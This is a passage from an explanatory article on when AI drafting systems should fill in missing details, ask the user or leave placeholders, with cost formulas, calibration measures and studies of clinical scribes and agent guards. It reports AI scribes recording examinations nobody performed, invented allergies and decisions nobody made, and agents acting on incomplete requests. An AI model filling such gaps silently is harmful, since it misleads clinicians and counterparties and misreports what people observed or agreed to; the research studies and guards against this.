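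Fox and colleagues also measured how much their method affected the result. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge the candidates again with only the review instruction changed. Under the original strict instruction to reject whatever it could, the model had verified 9.3% of them. When told to apply the standard of an informal reviewer before sign-off, it verified 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one verified error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged 54.8% of the same notes, compared with 27.8% for Claude.

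The "one note in three" figure is based on one strict standard, and there is no independent answer key to show which standard is right. The strict count may well be too low, because the two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real errors. But the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may have tended to agree with what they were shown.

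The strict standard is especially likely to exclude errors about commitments. The models verified 32.2% of candidate errors about a wrong dose or measurement, which a reviewer can check against a number in the transcript, but only 4.5% of those in which a plan or possibility was recorded as done or definite. The census may therefore understate how often scribes record decisions that nobody made.

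Other limits apply to the whole study. The consultations used actors, simulations or scripts, and the products received them as replayed audio or transcripts. The study had no clinician-written notes for comparison and didn't measure how many errors a clinician would catch before signing. The researchers also sell evaluation tools, though they used none of their commercial products here and published their prompts and findings.

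### Whether confidence can ever be enough

The errors in the census suggest a strict rule: a system should hand back testimony, consent and commitments however confident it is.

The telephone examinations show why even a very likely guess can't replace testimony. Suppose a patient phones about a mild cold, and a system is 98% sure that the patient's chest would sound clear through a stethoscope. "Chest clear on examination" would still be false, because nobody examined the patient. The next doctor would also mistake it for an independent observation, though it adds nothing to what the patient said on the phone.

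A confidence threshold would have blocked the sentence if the system had applied it to whether the clinician listened to the chest, since the chance of that happening over the phone is close to zero. But a threshold doesn't help when the act is likely. Clinicians usually ask about allergies before they prescribe, so a system could be 95% sure that a patient denied having any during an inaudible stretch of audio. People check an allergy entry to find out about this patient, though, and an entry based on what patients usually say would be wrong for the patients with allergies, whom it should protect. One scribe in the census made the opposite error. The patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, who might have needed aspirin urgently.

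Consent or a commitment exists only once the person decides to give it. An accurate forecast of that decision doesn't replace it, partly because asking can change the answer. For example, a seller who has never thought about liability may want to think about it once asked. In the census, one consultation offered a choice between two antibiotics, but the note recorded that prescriptions had been issued for both.

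There are good arguments against applying the rule to everything, however. Letters and contracts are full of small commitments, such as "I will call you next week" or a request to reply within 14 days, and a system that asked about each one would be too tedious to use. People also delegate choices. A firm that has told the system to use its standard terms has already made the choice, and the system only has to look it up. And a draft binds nobody until somebody signs or sends it, so people can strike out terms they dislike, as employers often do with terms their human assistants propose.

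A ban on inference would also rule out many harmless statements. Fox and colleagues cite a study by a vendor's research team in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences were counted as supported. The vendor benefits from the lower figure, but much of what a strict reviewer flags may be ordinary medical shorthand.

The argument from signing depends on whether the person notices what they are signing. A narrower rule is therefore more sensible. A system should never silently state that somebody observed, did or agreed to something unless the material supports it. For an open choice, it can propose a term if the draft marks it as a proposal and the person must accept it before it takes effect. Proposals are riskier for testimony, particularly in police narratives, because somebody who reads a plausible account may accept it in place of what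 they remember. For small courtesies, a system can use ordinary judgement, since they are unlikely to harm anyone.

### Writing the rule into the prompt

*Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts clinical notes from transcripts under a written guard. The guard bars the model from adding standard phrases to the treatment plan, such as "follow-up in N weeks", unless that specific action was discussed in the dialogue. Plausible language that wasn't discussed counts as fabrication, and every item in the plan must trace to a statement in the dialogue.

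The guard still allows ordinary inference. A separate checker accepts "elevated BP" if the dialogue gives a high blood pressure reading, but rejects "hypertension" if the only evidence is that the patient takes tablets for it.

It's hard to tell how well the guard works, partly because the researchers report no run without it. With it, the two models tested scored 98.4% and 99.2% on factual accuracy. But the step that extracts claims from the plan skips generic phrases such as "educate the patient" as unverifiable, even though the guard forbids them. Claims that are "clinically reasonable but never stated" don't lower the accuracy score either, though the system still rejects the note if it grades one as critical.

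The prompt also told the models to write "Not documented" where the dialogue gave no main complaint. GPT-4.1 used such marks for all kinds of missing details, 3.44 times per note on average. A small model the researchers had fine-tuned on existing notes never used them, despite having the same prompt. It had probably learned the style of those notes, so builders should check that the marks appear in their system's output.

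Mohammadi's experiment gives better evidence that an instruction can work. A single sentence nearly eliminated unsupported claims, but it also led the smaller model to withhold 7% of the parts that its material did cover.

The format of the answer can also override an instruction. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked thirteen models questions that the input couldn't answer, such as the mood of the replies to a post with no visible replies. In free text, GPT-5.5 said 98% of the time that there was no reply data. When the answer format had a required field for the mood, the same model invented a mood in all 40 attempts. Offering "insufficient evidence" as a permitted value helped only the most advanced models, and all nine open-weight models ignored it. In four of six models, the required field overrode an explicit instruction not to infer the mood.

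A template that requires a patient's name could cause inventions like "Gemzar" in the same way, though nobody has tested whether that happened in the census. A builder can avoid the problem by sorting the gaps before the model drafts. If the software finds that no name is available, it can insert the placeholder itself instead of asking the model to fill the field.

### Checking where a filled value came from

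A system can also check values after the model has proposed them. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built ProvenanceGuard, which intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. An action might be sending $30 to a named person, so the amount and the recipient are values the agent has filled in. Let *E* be the set of facts that the user's request states or that earlier steps returned. A value *v* passes only if

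there is some *e* in *E* from which *v* can be derived.

The value doesn't have to appear word for word. If a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the guard accepts $1,700. It then checks whether the context supports only one action. If a user says "handle it" about a payment request, both paying and declining would fit, so the guard blocks the payment and the agent has to ask.

The researchers tested the guard with eleven models on recordings of agents at work. In 148 recordings the agent had gone wrong, mostly because it acted on an incomplete request. The guard let through 2.1% of these on average, against 44.3% for a model that only judged whether the action was right. It also wrongly stopped 14.5% of the 34 recordings in which the agent had acted correctly, against 10.9% for the simple judge, but the sample is too small to show whether that difference is real. On a second benchmark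 with a broader mix of errors, the guard did less well but still let through fewer faulty recordings than the simple judge, 18.7% against 32.4%.

The guard would leave much of a draft unchecked. It skips free text, such as the body of an email, because nobody expects every sentence there to have a source. It could check the price in a contract, but not a claim that the tenant's computer is essential for work. A drafting system would have to trace the details in free text separately.

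Even then, the guard might accept December 20 as the date of sale because it matches the pick-up date. The check for other possible actions might not help, because it counts only alternatives whose values also have a source, and December 13 appears nowhere in the seller's message.

A stricter rule would require the right kind of source for each type of gap. A date of sale would have to come from words about the sale, an examination finding from the words of the person who examined the patient, and a prescription from a decision to prescribe. Under this rule, the pick-up date, the patient's description of a rash and the discussion of two antibiotics would not qualify as sources. She and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and it would work only if a model could reliably tell who had observed or decided what. The scribes in the census couldn't always do that. One listed a temperature the patient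 had taken at home as an observed measurement.

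## Comparing the costs of filling, asking and marking

Some gaps concern what somebody saw, did or agreed to, and the system has to hand these back to a person however sure it is of the answer. For other gaps, it can estimate the downside of filling, asking and marking, and choose the option with the smallest. A guess that is 95% likely to be right may be fine for the greeting of a letter but far too risky for the price of a car.

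### A threshold for filling

The comparison needs eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the system's best guess is right |
| *L* | Loss if a wrong value survives into the final document |
| *d* | Chance that a reviewer catches a wrong value |
| *k* | Cost of correcting a wrong value that somebody catches |
| *a* | Cost of asking |
| *m* | Cost of completing a placeholder |
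| *s* | Chance that a placeholder survives unfilled |
| *S* | Loss if it does |

If the system fills the gap correctly, it costs nothing. If the guess is wrong, there are two possibilities. With probability *d* a reviewer catches the error and somebody spends *k* fixing it. Otherwise the error survives and costs *L*. A wrong value therefore costs, on average,

*E* = (1 − *d*)*L* + *dk*.

The guess is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so filling costs (1 − *p*)*E*.

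Asking incurs an interruption cost, *a*, whether or not the guess would have been right. Researchers have measured parts of this cost. Marking costs *m* + *sS*, where *m* covers the work of completing the placeholder and *sS* covers the occasional placeholder that nobody completes.

Neither of these depends on *p*, so the system can choose between asking and marking without knowing how good its guess is. Let *H* be the cheaper of the two. Filling wins when (1 − *p*)*E* < *H*, or

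*p* > 1 − *H*/*E*.

If *H* is larger than *E*, handing the gap back costs more than a wrong value, so the system should fill the gap however poor its guess is.

### The price and the greeting

Take the price of the car, with all costs in dollars. A wrong price that survives costs $500, the seller has an even chance of catching it, a correction costs $5 and a question costs $2. A wrong price then costs 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 5 = $252.50 on average, and filling beats asking only if

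*p* > 1 − 2/252.5 = 0.992.

At 95% confidence, filling would cost about $12.60, six times as much as asking. A system could hardly be 99.2% sure of a price from "I am selling a car to Reed Thomas". It might be that sure if it found a message in which the seller and Thomas agree on $475, but then it would be looking up the price rather than guessing it.

Suppose the system also writes the covering email and doesn't know whether the seller would start with "Dear Reed" or "Dear Mr Thomas". The wrong greeting costs $2 if it goes out, the seller catches it 90% of the time, and changing it costs 50 cents. The average cost of a wrong greeting is therefore 0.1 × $2 + 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.65. A question still costs $2, so the system should guess, even if its guess were certain to be wrong.

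A placeholder for the price might cost $1 to complete and have a 2% chance of surviving into the signed contract, where it would cost $100 to sort out. Its expected cost is $3, so asking is better. If the seller has gone to bed and a question would hold up the draft until morning, asking might cost $10, and the placeholder is better. But if the software sends the contract to Reed Thomas without anybody reading it first, the placeholder might survive half the time, which raises its expected cost to $51, so asking is better even if it means waiting until morning.

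### Cheap corrections

When the user sees every mistake and can fix it as easily as answer a question, *d* is 1 and *k* is no larger than *a*. Asking is then never better than filling the gap. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested this with REVOIR, a system that simulates the user's likely replies and asks only if asking has the higher expected value after costs. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods, which asked more.

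The users in that test were language models, and real people may correct less reliably. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played an operator who knows facts that a planning agent needs, such as when a driver must be back. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The participants were told to answer only questions about a specific object, which may have made them less forthcoming than a seller would be. Still, a user who writes "that's not right" has caught the error without fixing it, so *k* should allow for further rounds. If each reply had a 57% chance of containing the correction, a fix would take about 1.75 replies on average.

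### When a flag is worth its space

A flagged assumption is a fill with a higher chance of being caught. It also costs the reader something, say *f*, to read and consider the flag. If the flag raises the chance of catching an error from *d* to *d*′, a flagged assumption costs

*f* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *d*′)*L* + *d*′*k*].

For the price, let *f* be 50 cents and *d*′ be 0.95. A flagged wrong price then costs $29.75 on average, instead of $252.50. The system should ask when its confidence is below about 95%, fill in the price and flag it between 95% and 99.8%, and fill it in without a flag above that.

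The middle range depends heavily on whether the seller reads the flags. If they don't, *d*′ is no higher than *d* and the flag is only clutter. A seller may stop reading flags in a contract that has thirty of them, so each extra flag makes the others less effective. Flagging is better than filling silently only if its benefit, (1 − *p*)(*d*′ − *d*)(*L* − *k*), exceeds *f*. For the greeting, that benefit is at most 15 cents, because the seller catches 90% of wrong greetings anyway and little is at stake, so the system should never flag it.

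### Several questions in one message

The first question in a message costs more than the ones after it, because the seller has to stop, open the message and recall the sale. Suppose a message costs $1.50 to deal with, plus 50 cents per question. A single question still costs $2, but if the system already has to ask about the price, adding the sale date costs only 50 cents. The threshold for filling in the date without asking is then higher. If a wrong date costs $100 on average, the system should fill it in above 98% confidence when the date is the only open question, and above 99.5% when the seller is already getting a message.

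The system therefore has to decide about all the gaps together:

1. For each gap, subtract the 50 cents from the cost of the cheapest way to settle it without asking.
2. Keep the gaps for which the difference is positive.
3. Send the message if these differences add up to more than $1.50.

Suppose four gaps would cost $1 each to fill, and asking about any one of them would cost $2. No single gap is worth a question. But asking about all four together costs $3.50, which is less than the $4 it would cost to fill them, so the system should ask about all four.

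The sum assumes that the tenth question is no more of a burden than the second, which can't stay true as the questions add up. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in their method in *Value of Information* and list it as a limitation.

### When the person's answer may be wrong

So far the seller has always answered correctly. If the answer is right with probability *q*, and a reviewer is as likely to catch the seller's errors as the system's, asking costs *a* + (1 − *q*)*E*. Filling wins when

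*p* > *q* − *a*/*E*.

If the seller is right about the price 98% of the time, the threshold for filling it in without asking falls from 99.2% to 97.2%. If the system is more likely to be right than the person, asking only makes things worse, as when it asks a tenant which pipe failed.

A seller who typed $4,750 for $475 will probably miss the mistake again when checking the draft, so *d* is lower for people's own errors than for other people's. But the system can compare the answer with its own guess. If the seller's advertisement gave $475 and the seller answers $4,750, the system can ask again, which makes asking more reliable than *q* implies.

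### Chow and Horvitz

The threshold is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition program that may decline to classify an item. The program should decline whenever the most likely class has a probability below 1 − *t*. For a given error rate, no other rule declines fewer items. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) also credits Chow with the version based on costs, in which the aim is to minimize expected loss. If each error costs *L*, each refusal costs *a* and nobody checks the output, *t* is *a*/*L*, and the result is the threshold above with *d* set to zero. (A developer can also train a model with a scoring rule that has the same break-even point.)

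Chow's rule relies on accurate probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class, which improved results on remote-sensing images. A builder could similarly set a separate threshold for each kind of gap. If a model's guesses at dates are wrong more often than its stated confidence implies, dates need a higher threshold than one based on their costs alone.

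Horvitz worked out thresholds for the choice that LookOut, his email scheduler, made between doing nothing, asking and acting. Here *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, and each combination of what the program does and what the user wants has a value between 0 and 1. The expected value of acting is then

*p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted),

and the other two options have the same form. Each is a straight line as *p* rises, and the best option changes where the lines cross. Here is an example with invented values:

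| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule it | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 30%, ask between 30% and about 86%, and schedule the appointment above that. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that failing to help is worse when they are rushed, which lowers it.

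A low *p* in LookOut means that the user probably wants nothing, so doing nothing is right. Drafting differs here because the contract still needs a price for the car, even when a low *p* means that the system's guess is poor.

### What an answer is worth

An answer has value only if it could change what the system writes. Decision analysts use the term "expected value of perfect information" for the expected gain from an answer that is certain to be right. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) includes a worked example by Ronald Howard about buying a used car. The buyer, Joe, expects to make $60 if the car is good and lose $100 if it is a lemon, and the chance of a lemon is 20%. His expected profit from buying is 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = $28.

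A stranger offers to tell Joe, from the serial number, which kind of car it is. Knowing this, Joe would buy the car only if it was good, and could expect to make 0.8 × $60 = $48. He can expect $28 without the information, so it is worth $20 to him.

Then the dealer offers a guarantee, with which Joe would make $20 on a good car and $40 on a lemon. That averages $24, so the guarantee isn't worth buying on its own. But it raises the value of the stranger's information from $20 to $28, because if Joe learned that the car was a lemon, he could now buy it with the guarantee and make $40. The value of an answer to a drafting system's question likewise depends on what else the system could write.

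Suppose the seller and Reed Thomas have already agreed who pays for defects, but the seller forgot to mention it. The system can draft an as-is contract or one that makes the seller liable. It estimates a 70% chance that they agreed to an as-is sale. The costs below already account for review.

| | They agreed as-is (70%) | They agreed seller liable (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-is contract | $0 | $300 | $90 |
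| Liability contract | $60 | $0 | $42 |

A wrong as-is clause costs more because Reed Thomas may have to pay for repairs that the seller promised to cover. The opposite mistake is cheaper because sellers tend to notice clauses that cost them money. If the system gets no answer, the liability contract is the better draft, even though it is less likely to match what the two agreed. A system that always fills in the most probable value would wrongly choose the as-is clause.

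A reliable answer would reduce the expected cost from $42 to zero, so it is worth $42, well above the $2 cost of asking. If the seller misremembers 10% of the time in either direction, the remaining expected cost is 0.03 × 300 + 0.07 × 60 = $13.20, so the answer is worth $28.80. Howard notes that a source can be wrong through "incompetence or mendacity or both", and a seller who doesn't want to pay for repairs has a reason to say the deal was as-is.

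Since this gap concerns an agreement, the system has to hand it back even if the answer were worth only 50 cents. The calculation still helps decide how much trouble to take. An answer worth $28.80 would justify holding up the draft overnight.

Some missing facts are not worth asking about because they would not change what gets written. The contract needs the price, but the seller's reason for selling would not change either draft. A fact can also affect how good the outcome is without changing the best choice. In a task from Tang and colleagues, a planner chooses a blend of ingredients for sweets. Today's price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so a planner who knows the other facts gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose, however, does change the best blend.

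Current models are poor at distinguishing facts that change the best plan from similar-sounding facts that don't. Tang and colleagues tested four leading models on pairs of such facts. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that change the plan and 32% to 41% of those that don't. So a builder shouldn't assume that a model that asks questions will ask the valuable ones.

### Does the calculation beat a fixed threshold?

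Dong and colleagues compared a value-of-information policy with simpler policies in a guessing game. A correct guess was worth 1 point in rounds about animals and 10 points in rounds about diseases. The researchers varied the penalty for each question and searched for the best simple policy at each penalty.

| Cost per question | Best simple policy | Its score | Score with value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
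| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

These figures are for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. The best simple policy changed with the cost of asking, as the formula predicts, so a confidence threshold that suits one product may be wrong for another. Calculating the value of each question did better than the simple policies, without any tuning, when the cost of asking was low. It did worse when the cost was high, and at the highest cost it still asked questions that weren't worth asking. This may be partly because the method relies on the model's own probability estimates, which the researchers found less reliable for diseases than for animals.

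### If the costs are guesses

The $500 cost of a wrong price is a guess, but a builder who avoids the formula still has to guess. Horvitz points out that designers and users can set thresholds directly, and that any such threshold implies a set of costs. If a question costs $2, a rule to ask below 95% confidence implies that a wrong value costs $2/0.05 = $40. That is too low for the price of the car and about sixty times too high for the greeting. This calculation is a quick way to check a threshold that somebody chose because it sounded careful.

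It also helps to change one number at a time and see whether the decision changes. For the price:

| Change | Fill only above |
|---|---|
| None | 99.2% |
| Surviving error costs $250 | 98.4% |
| Surviving error costs $1,000 | 99.6% |
| Reviewer catches 25% of errors | 99.5% |
| Reviewer catches 90% of errors | 96.3% |
| Correction costs $50 | 99.3% |
| Question costs $0.50 | 99.8% |
| Question costs $10 | 96.0% |

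If the system is 60% sure of the price, it should ask in every row. The costs have to be estimated carefully only when its confidence is between about 96% and 99.8%, and near the threshold the two options cost almost the same, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Joe's case is similar. Without having a mechanic test the car, he is left with an expected $28, compared with $32.60, $32.66 and $32.87 under three test plans, so his choice of plan matters much less than whether he tests at all.

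An error in *p* is more dangerous. If a system is 99.5% confident but right only 90% of the time, it will calculate an expected loss of $1.26 and fill in the price, when the true expected loss is $25.25. Models' stated confidence is often unreliable, so most of the work in applying the rule is estimating *p*.

### When somebody else bears the loss

The seller saves $2 when the system doesn't ask, but Reed Thomas may pay for the mistake. If he would bear $400 of the $500 loss and the system counts only the seller's $100, the threshold drops from 99.2% to 96.2%. At a minimum, a builder should count everyone's losses in *L*, including those of people who never use the system.

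Some would say that adding up costs isn't enough, because it lets the seller's convenience justify a risk that Reed Thomas never accepted. Howard takes this view of physical danger in a paper in the same collection, arguing that nobody may impose a large risk of death on another person without consent. He accepts that society has to tolerate small risks, much as it distinguishes a pat on the back from battery. He would require anyone who wants to impose more than the tolerated level to show insurance that covers the damages.

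The same structure works for drafting, even though a wrong price is much less serious than a risk of death. The system can compare costs as usual up to some level of harm to outsiders, and above that level it hands the gap back regardless of the comparison. A builder of a system for medical notes might set that level very low, since the patient bears nearly all the harm from a wrong dose and the clinician gets nearly all the time saved.

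### Different users

A single set of costs won't suit everybody. LookOut let users enter their own values for each outcome or just set the two thresholds. REVOIR also uses costs supplied by the user. Most people won't want to assign a value to every outcome before drafting a letter, so a drafting system would probably need sensible defaults and one setting for how often it asks.

Such a setting changes only *a*, which can be misleading. If a user puts the annoyance of each question at $10 and catches half of all errors, the threshold for the price is 96.0%. But impatient people may also skim the draft. If this user catches only 10% of errors, the threshold goes back up to 97.8%. So when somebody chooses to get fewer questions, the system shouldn't assume that they are willing to check more of the draft.

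### A document nobody decided on

Filling each gap can be sensible on its own even when filling all of them is not. Suppose a contract has 50 details, the system is 99% sure of each, and the guesses are independent. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If each wrong value costs $100, the expected cost of a fill is $1, which is less than the $2 cost of asking a question, but the expected cost of all 50 fills is $50. The system can avoid some of this problem by deciding about all the gaps together. If a message costs $1.50 plus 50 cents a question, asking all 50 at once would cost $26.50, but nobody wants to answer 50 questions, and they would probably answer badly. A broader question would be better, such as whether the seller wants the same terms as in their last sale.

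Adding up separate costs also misses how gaps affect each other. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, an agent plans rides for two vehicles without knowing that no passenger may ride for longer than 25 minutes. The limit alone doesn't change the best plan. But once the other missing facts are in place, an agent that doesn't know about the limit can fall at least 14% short of the best plan, however cautiously it plans. In the car contract, a sale date a week before the pick-up and an as-is clause may each be harmless alone, but together they could leave Reed Thomas paying for damage that happens while the car is still in the seller's drive. A system should therefore group related gaps and compare whole versions of the contract, as in the example with two drafts.

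Part of the objection still holds. Even if every value is right, the seller may end up with a contract whose terms they never considered, and the formula doesn't count that as a loss because it counts only errors. A builder can limit the total expected loss from silent fills in one document, or have the system hand back a few of the choices that shape the rest. How many to hand back is a judgement about what the person ought to decide, which better estimates of *L* won't settle.

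### Deciding without numbers

A builder who doesn't want to estimate costs can sort gaps by how bad an error would be if nobody caught it, and whether somebody is likely to notice and undo it in time.

| | Easy to notice and undo | Easy to miss or hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Fill silently (the greeting of a draft email) | Fill if fairly sure; otherwise use neutral wording (the title of someone the user has never met) |
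| **High stakes** | Flag if very sure; otherwise ask (the sale date in a contract the seller will read before signing) | Ask, or leave a placeholder if nobody can answer yet (the price, or a dose in a note that goes straight to a pharmacy) |

The same gap can belong in different columns. The sale date belongs in the left column while the seller has an unsigned draft to read, but in the right column if the software sends the contract for signature automatically. If the system is already messaging the seller about something else, it should also ask about any high-stakes gap that it would otherwise have flagged.

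## Estimating how likely a filled-in value is to be right

The confidence threshold for filling in the price of the car was 99.2%, but that threshold is useful only if the system's confidence figure reflects how often it is right. A language model can produce such a figure in several ways. Most of these methods are better at ranking guesses by reliability than at predicting how often a guess will be right, and many don't separate doubt about the facts from doubt about what the user wants.

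### Filling some values and handing back the rest

In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Chow's reject rule to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener, which recast it as a trade-off between answering often and answering correctly.

A selective predictor needs three things. A predictor *f* proposes a value *f*(*x*) for each gap *x*, a score *s*(*x*) gives the confidence in that value, and a threshold *τ* decides what happens to it. The system fills the gap if *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* and otherwise abstains, which in drafting means handing the gap back. If it fills *C* gaps correctly and *E* wrongly out of *N*, then

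coverage = (*C* + *E*)/*N* and selective risk = *E*/(*C* + *E*).

Coverage is the share of gaps it fills, and selective risk is the share of those values that are wrong.

Suppose a system guesses ten values for a car contract and the seller later checks them all. In each row, the last two columns show the result of filling in every value down to that row and handing back the rest.

| Value | Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk |
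|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's name | 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% |
| Registration number | 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| Model of car | 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0% |
| Date of sale | 0.92 | No | 40% | 25% |
| Seller's address | 0.90 | Yes | 50% | 20% |
| Place of handover | 0.85 | Yes | 60% | 17% |
| Number of keys | 0.80 | Yes | 70% | 14% |
| Price | 0.70 | No | 80% | 25% |
| Method of payment | 0.60 | Yes | 90% | 22% |
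| Mileage | 0.50 | No | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve. At a threshold of 0.95, the system fills three gaps without an error, and at 0.80 it fills seven with one error. Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the selective risk, which is higher at 0.90 than at 0.80 because the system was very confident about a wrong date of sale.

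Researchers often compare two confidence scores by the area under this curve, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes as a popular summary. Here the area is the average of the last column, about 15%. A score that ranked the three errors last would get 6.5%, and one unrelated to correctness would average 30%.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are calibrated if values with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Values are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and the share of its values that were right, weighted by bin size. In the example, the five values with the highest confidence average 94.6%, but only 80% of them are right. The other five average 69%, and 60% are right. The expected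 calibration error is therefore 11.8 percentage points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It reflects both calibration and ranking, and is 0.18 here.

Ranking depends only on the order of the confidences. Its standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 21 pairs of one right and one wrong value, and the right value has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. Perfect ranking would score 1, and random ranking would average 0.5.

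The rule for deciding when to fill a gap compares the system's confidence with a fixed threshold, so it needs that confidence to be calibrated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a measure that shows the effect of poor calibration. A right answer scores 1 − *τ*, a wrong one loses *τ*, and abstaining scores zero, so answering beats abstaining only if the share of right answers exceeds *τ*. Suppose errors are serious enough to set the threshold at 90%, and the system is confident enough to fill five of ten gaps but gets only four right. It scores 4 × 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.5, whereas handing back all ten would have scored zero.

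A confidence score also needs to rank right values above wrong ones, which calibration doesn't guarantee. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a cost rule could only fill every gap or none. A builder can fix poor calibration by checking past values and replacing each score with the share of values at that score that were right. This won't fix a poor ranking, so it makes sense to choose a signal for how well it ranks values and then calibrate it on real documents.

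A high threshold takes a lot of checking. To be 95% sure that values above the price threshold are wrong less than 0.8% of the time, a builder would need to check about 370 of them and find no errors.

Yona and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to eliminating made-up facts is ranking right answers above wrong ones. In the published results they review, the AUROC for factual questions mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Many of the reviewed results are for old models such as GPT-4, and Yona and colleagues call their claim that models may never separate truth from error well enough a conjecture.

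Withholding a right value is also less serious in drafting than in a quiz, because the system asks a question or leaves a placeholder and the seller can still supply the value. Withholding a right price costs about $2.

### Sure of the answer, unsure of the question

A system can know the facts and still misread the request. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, give the example "Who wins at the end of friday night lights?" The question could refer to the film, the book or the television series, so a model may know all three endings but not which one the user wants. An ambiguity doesn't matter much when one reading is very unlikely, as with "She's from Boston", which could mean Boston, Georgia.

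The cost rule has to account for both kinds of doubt. If a system is 60% sure which of two cars the seller means, and 99% sure of that car's registration number, the number it writes has only about a 59% chance of being right. More searching can raise the 99% but not the 60%, because only the seller can say which car they mean. Li and colleagues' router makes this distinction when choosing between looking something up and asking.

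A single confidence figure can hide doubt about whether the usual answer fits the case at hand. A model may correctly assign a high probability to private car sales usually being as-is, then use that number as its confidence in the liability clause, even though this seller wants something else.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "$475" gives the chance that the model would write exactly that. This requires no extra computation from the model, but many commercial models don't expose the probabilities. The result is also lower when the same value can be written in several ways. For example, "December 20" and "20 December" split the probability between them, so each looks less certain than the date is. Longer values also get lower results,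 so some methods average over the tokens.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, or have it check its own answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared self-checking with token likelihood in small models. On a set of science questions, the half of answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked as most confident had an error rate of 46% using average likelihood and 32% using self-checking. Self-checking did slightly worse on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When the most confident 80% of a larger Qwen model's answers were kept, the error rate was 39.5% with self-checking and 37.5% with total likelihood. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it when checking its answer.

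A third signal is agreement between samples. The system generates the value several times and counts how often it gets the same one. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping answers that mean the same, then measuring how evenly they are spread over the groups. Suppose ten drafts give the date of sale as "December 20, 2024" five times, "20 December 2024" three times and "December 13, 2024" twice. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 1.49 bits. With the first two grouped together, the shares are 80% and 20%, and the entropy is

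−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits.

In one set of tests that Yona and colleagues cite, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. It can't detect a guess that the model makes every time, a weakness Richter and Papadakis also found in comparisons of whole drafts.

Finally, a builder with access to the model's internal activations can use them to train a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples of right and wrong answers. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) combines a confidence estimate from activations with a rule for abstaining when answering is expected to do more harm than abstaining, much like the threshold for filling a gap. But probes tend to do worse on material unlike their training examples, so one trained on trivia might be useless on employment contracts.

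In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) argues that only stated confidence is practical for agents that take many steps, because commercial models hide their probabilities and repeated sampling at every step is slow and expensive. Repeated sampling is more practical in drafting, because a contract might have only ten values that matter, and the system can limit the sampling to those.

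### Simulating the user's answers

Zhang and Choi wanted a signal that would respond to ambiguity in the request and ignore gaps in the model's knowledge. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model play both sides of a conversation:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
2. It answers that question ten times as if it were the user, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same.
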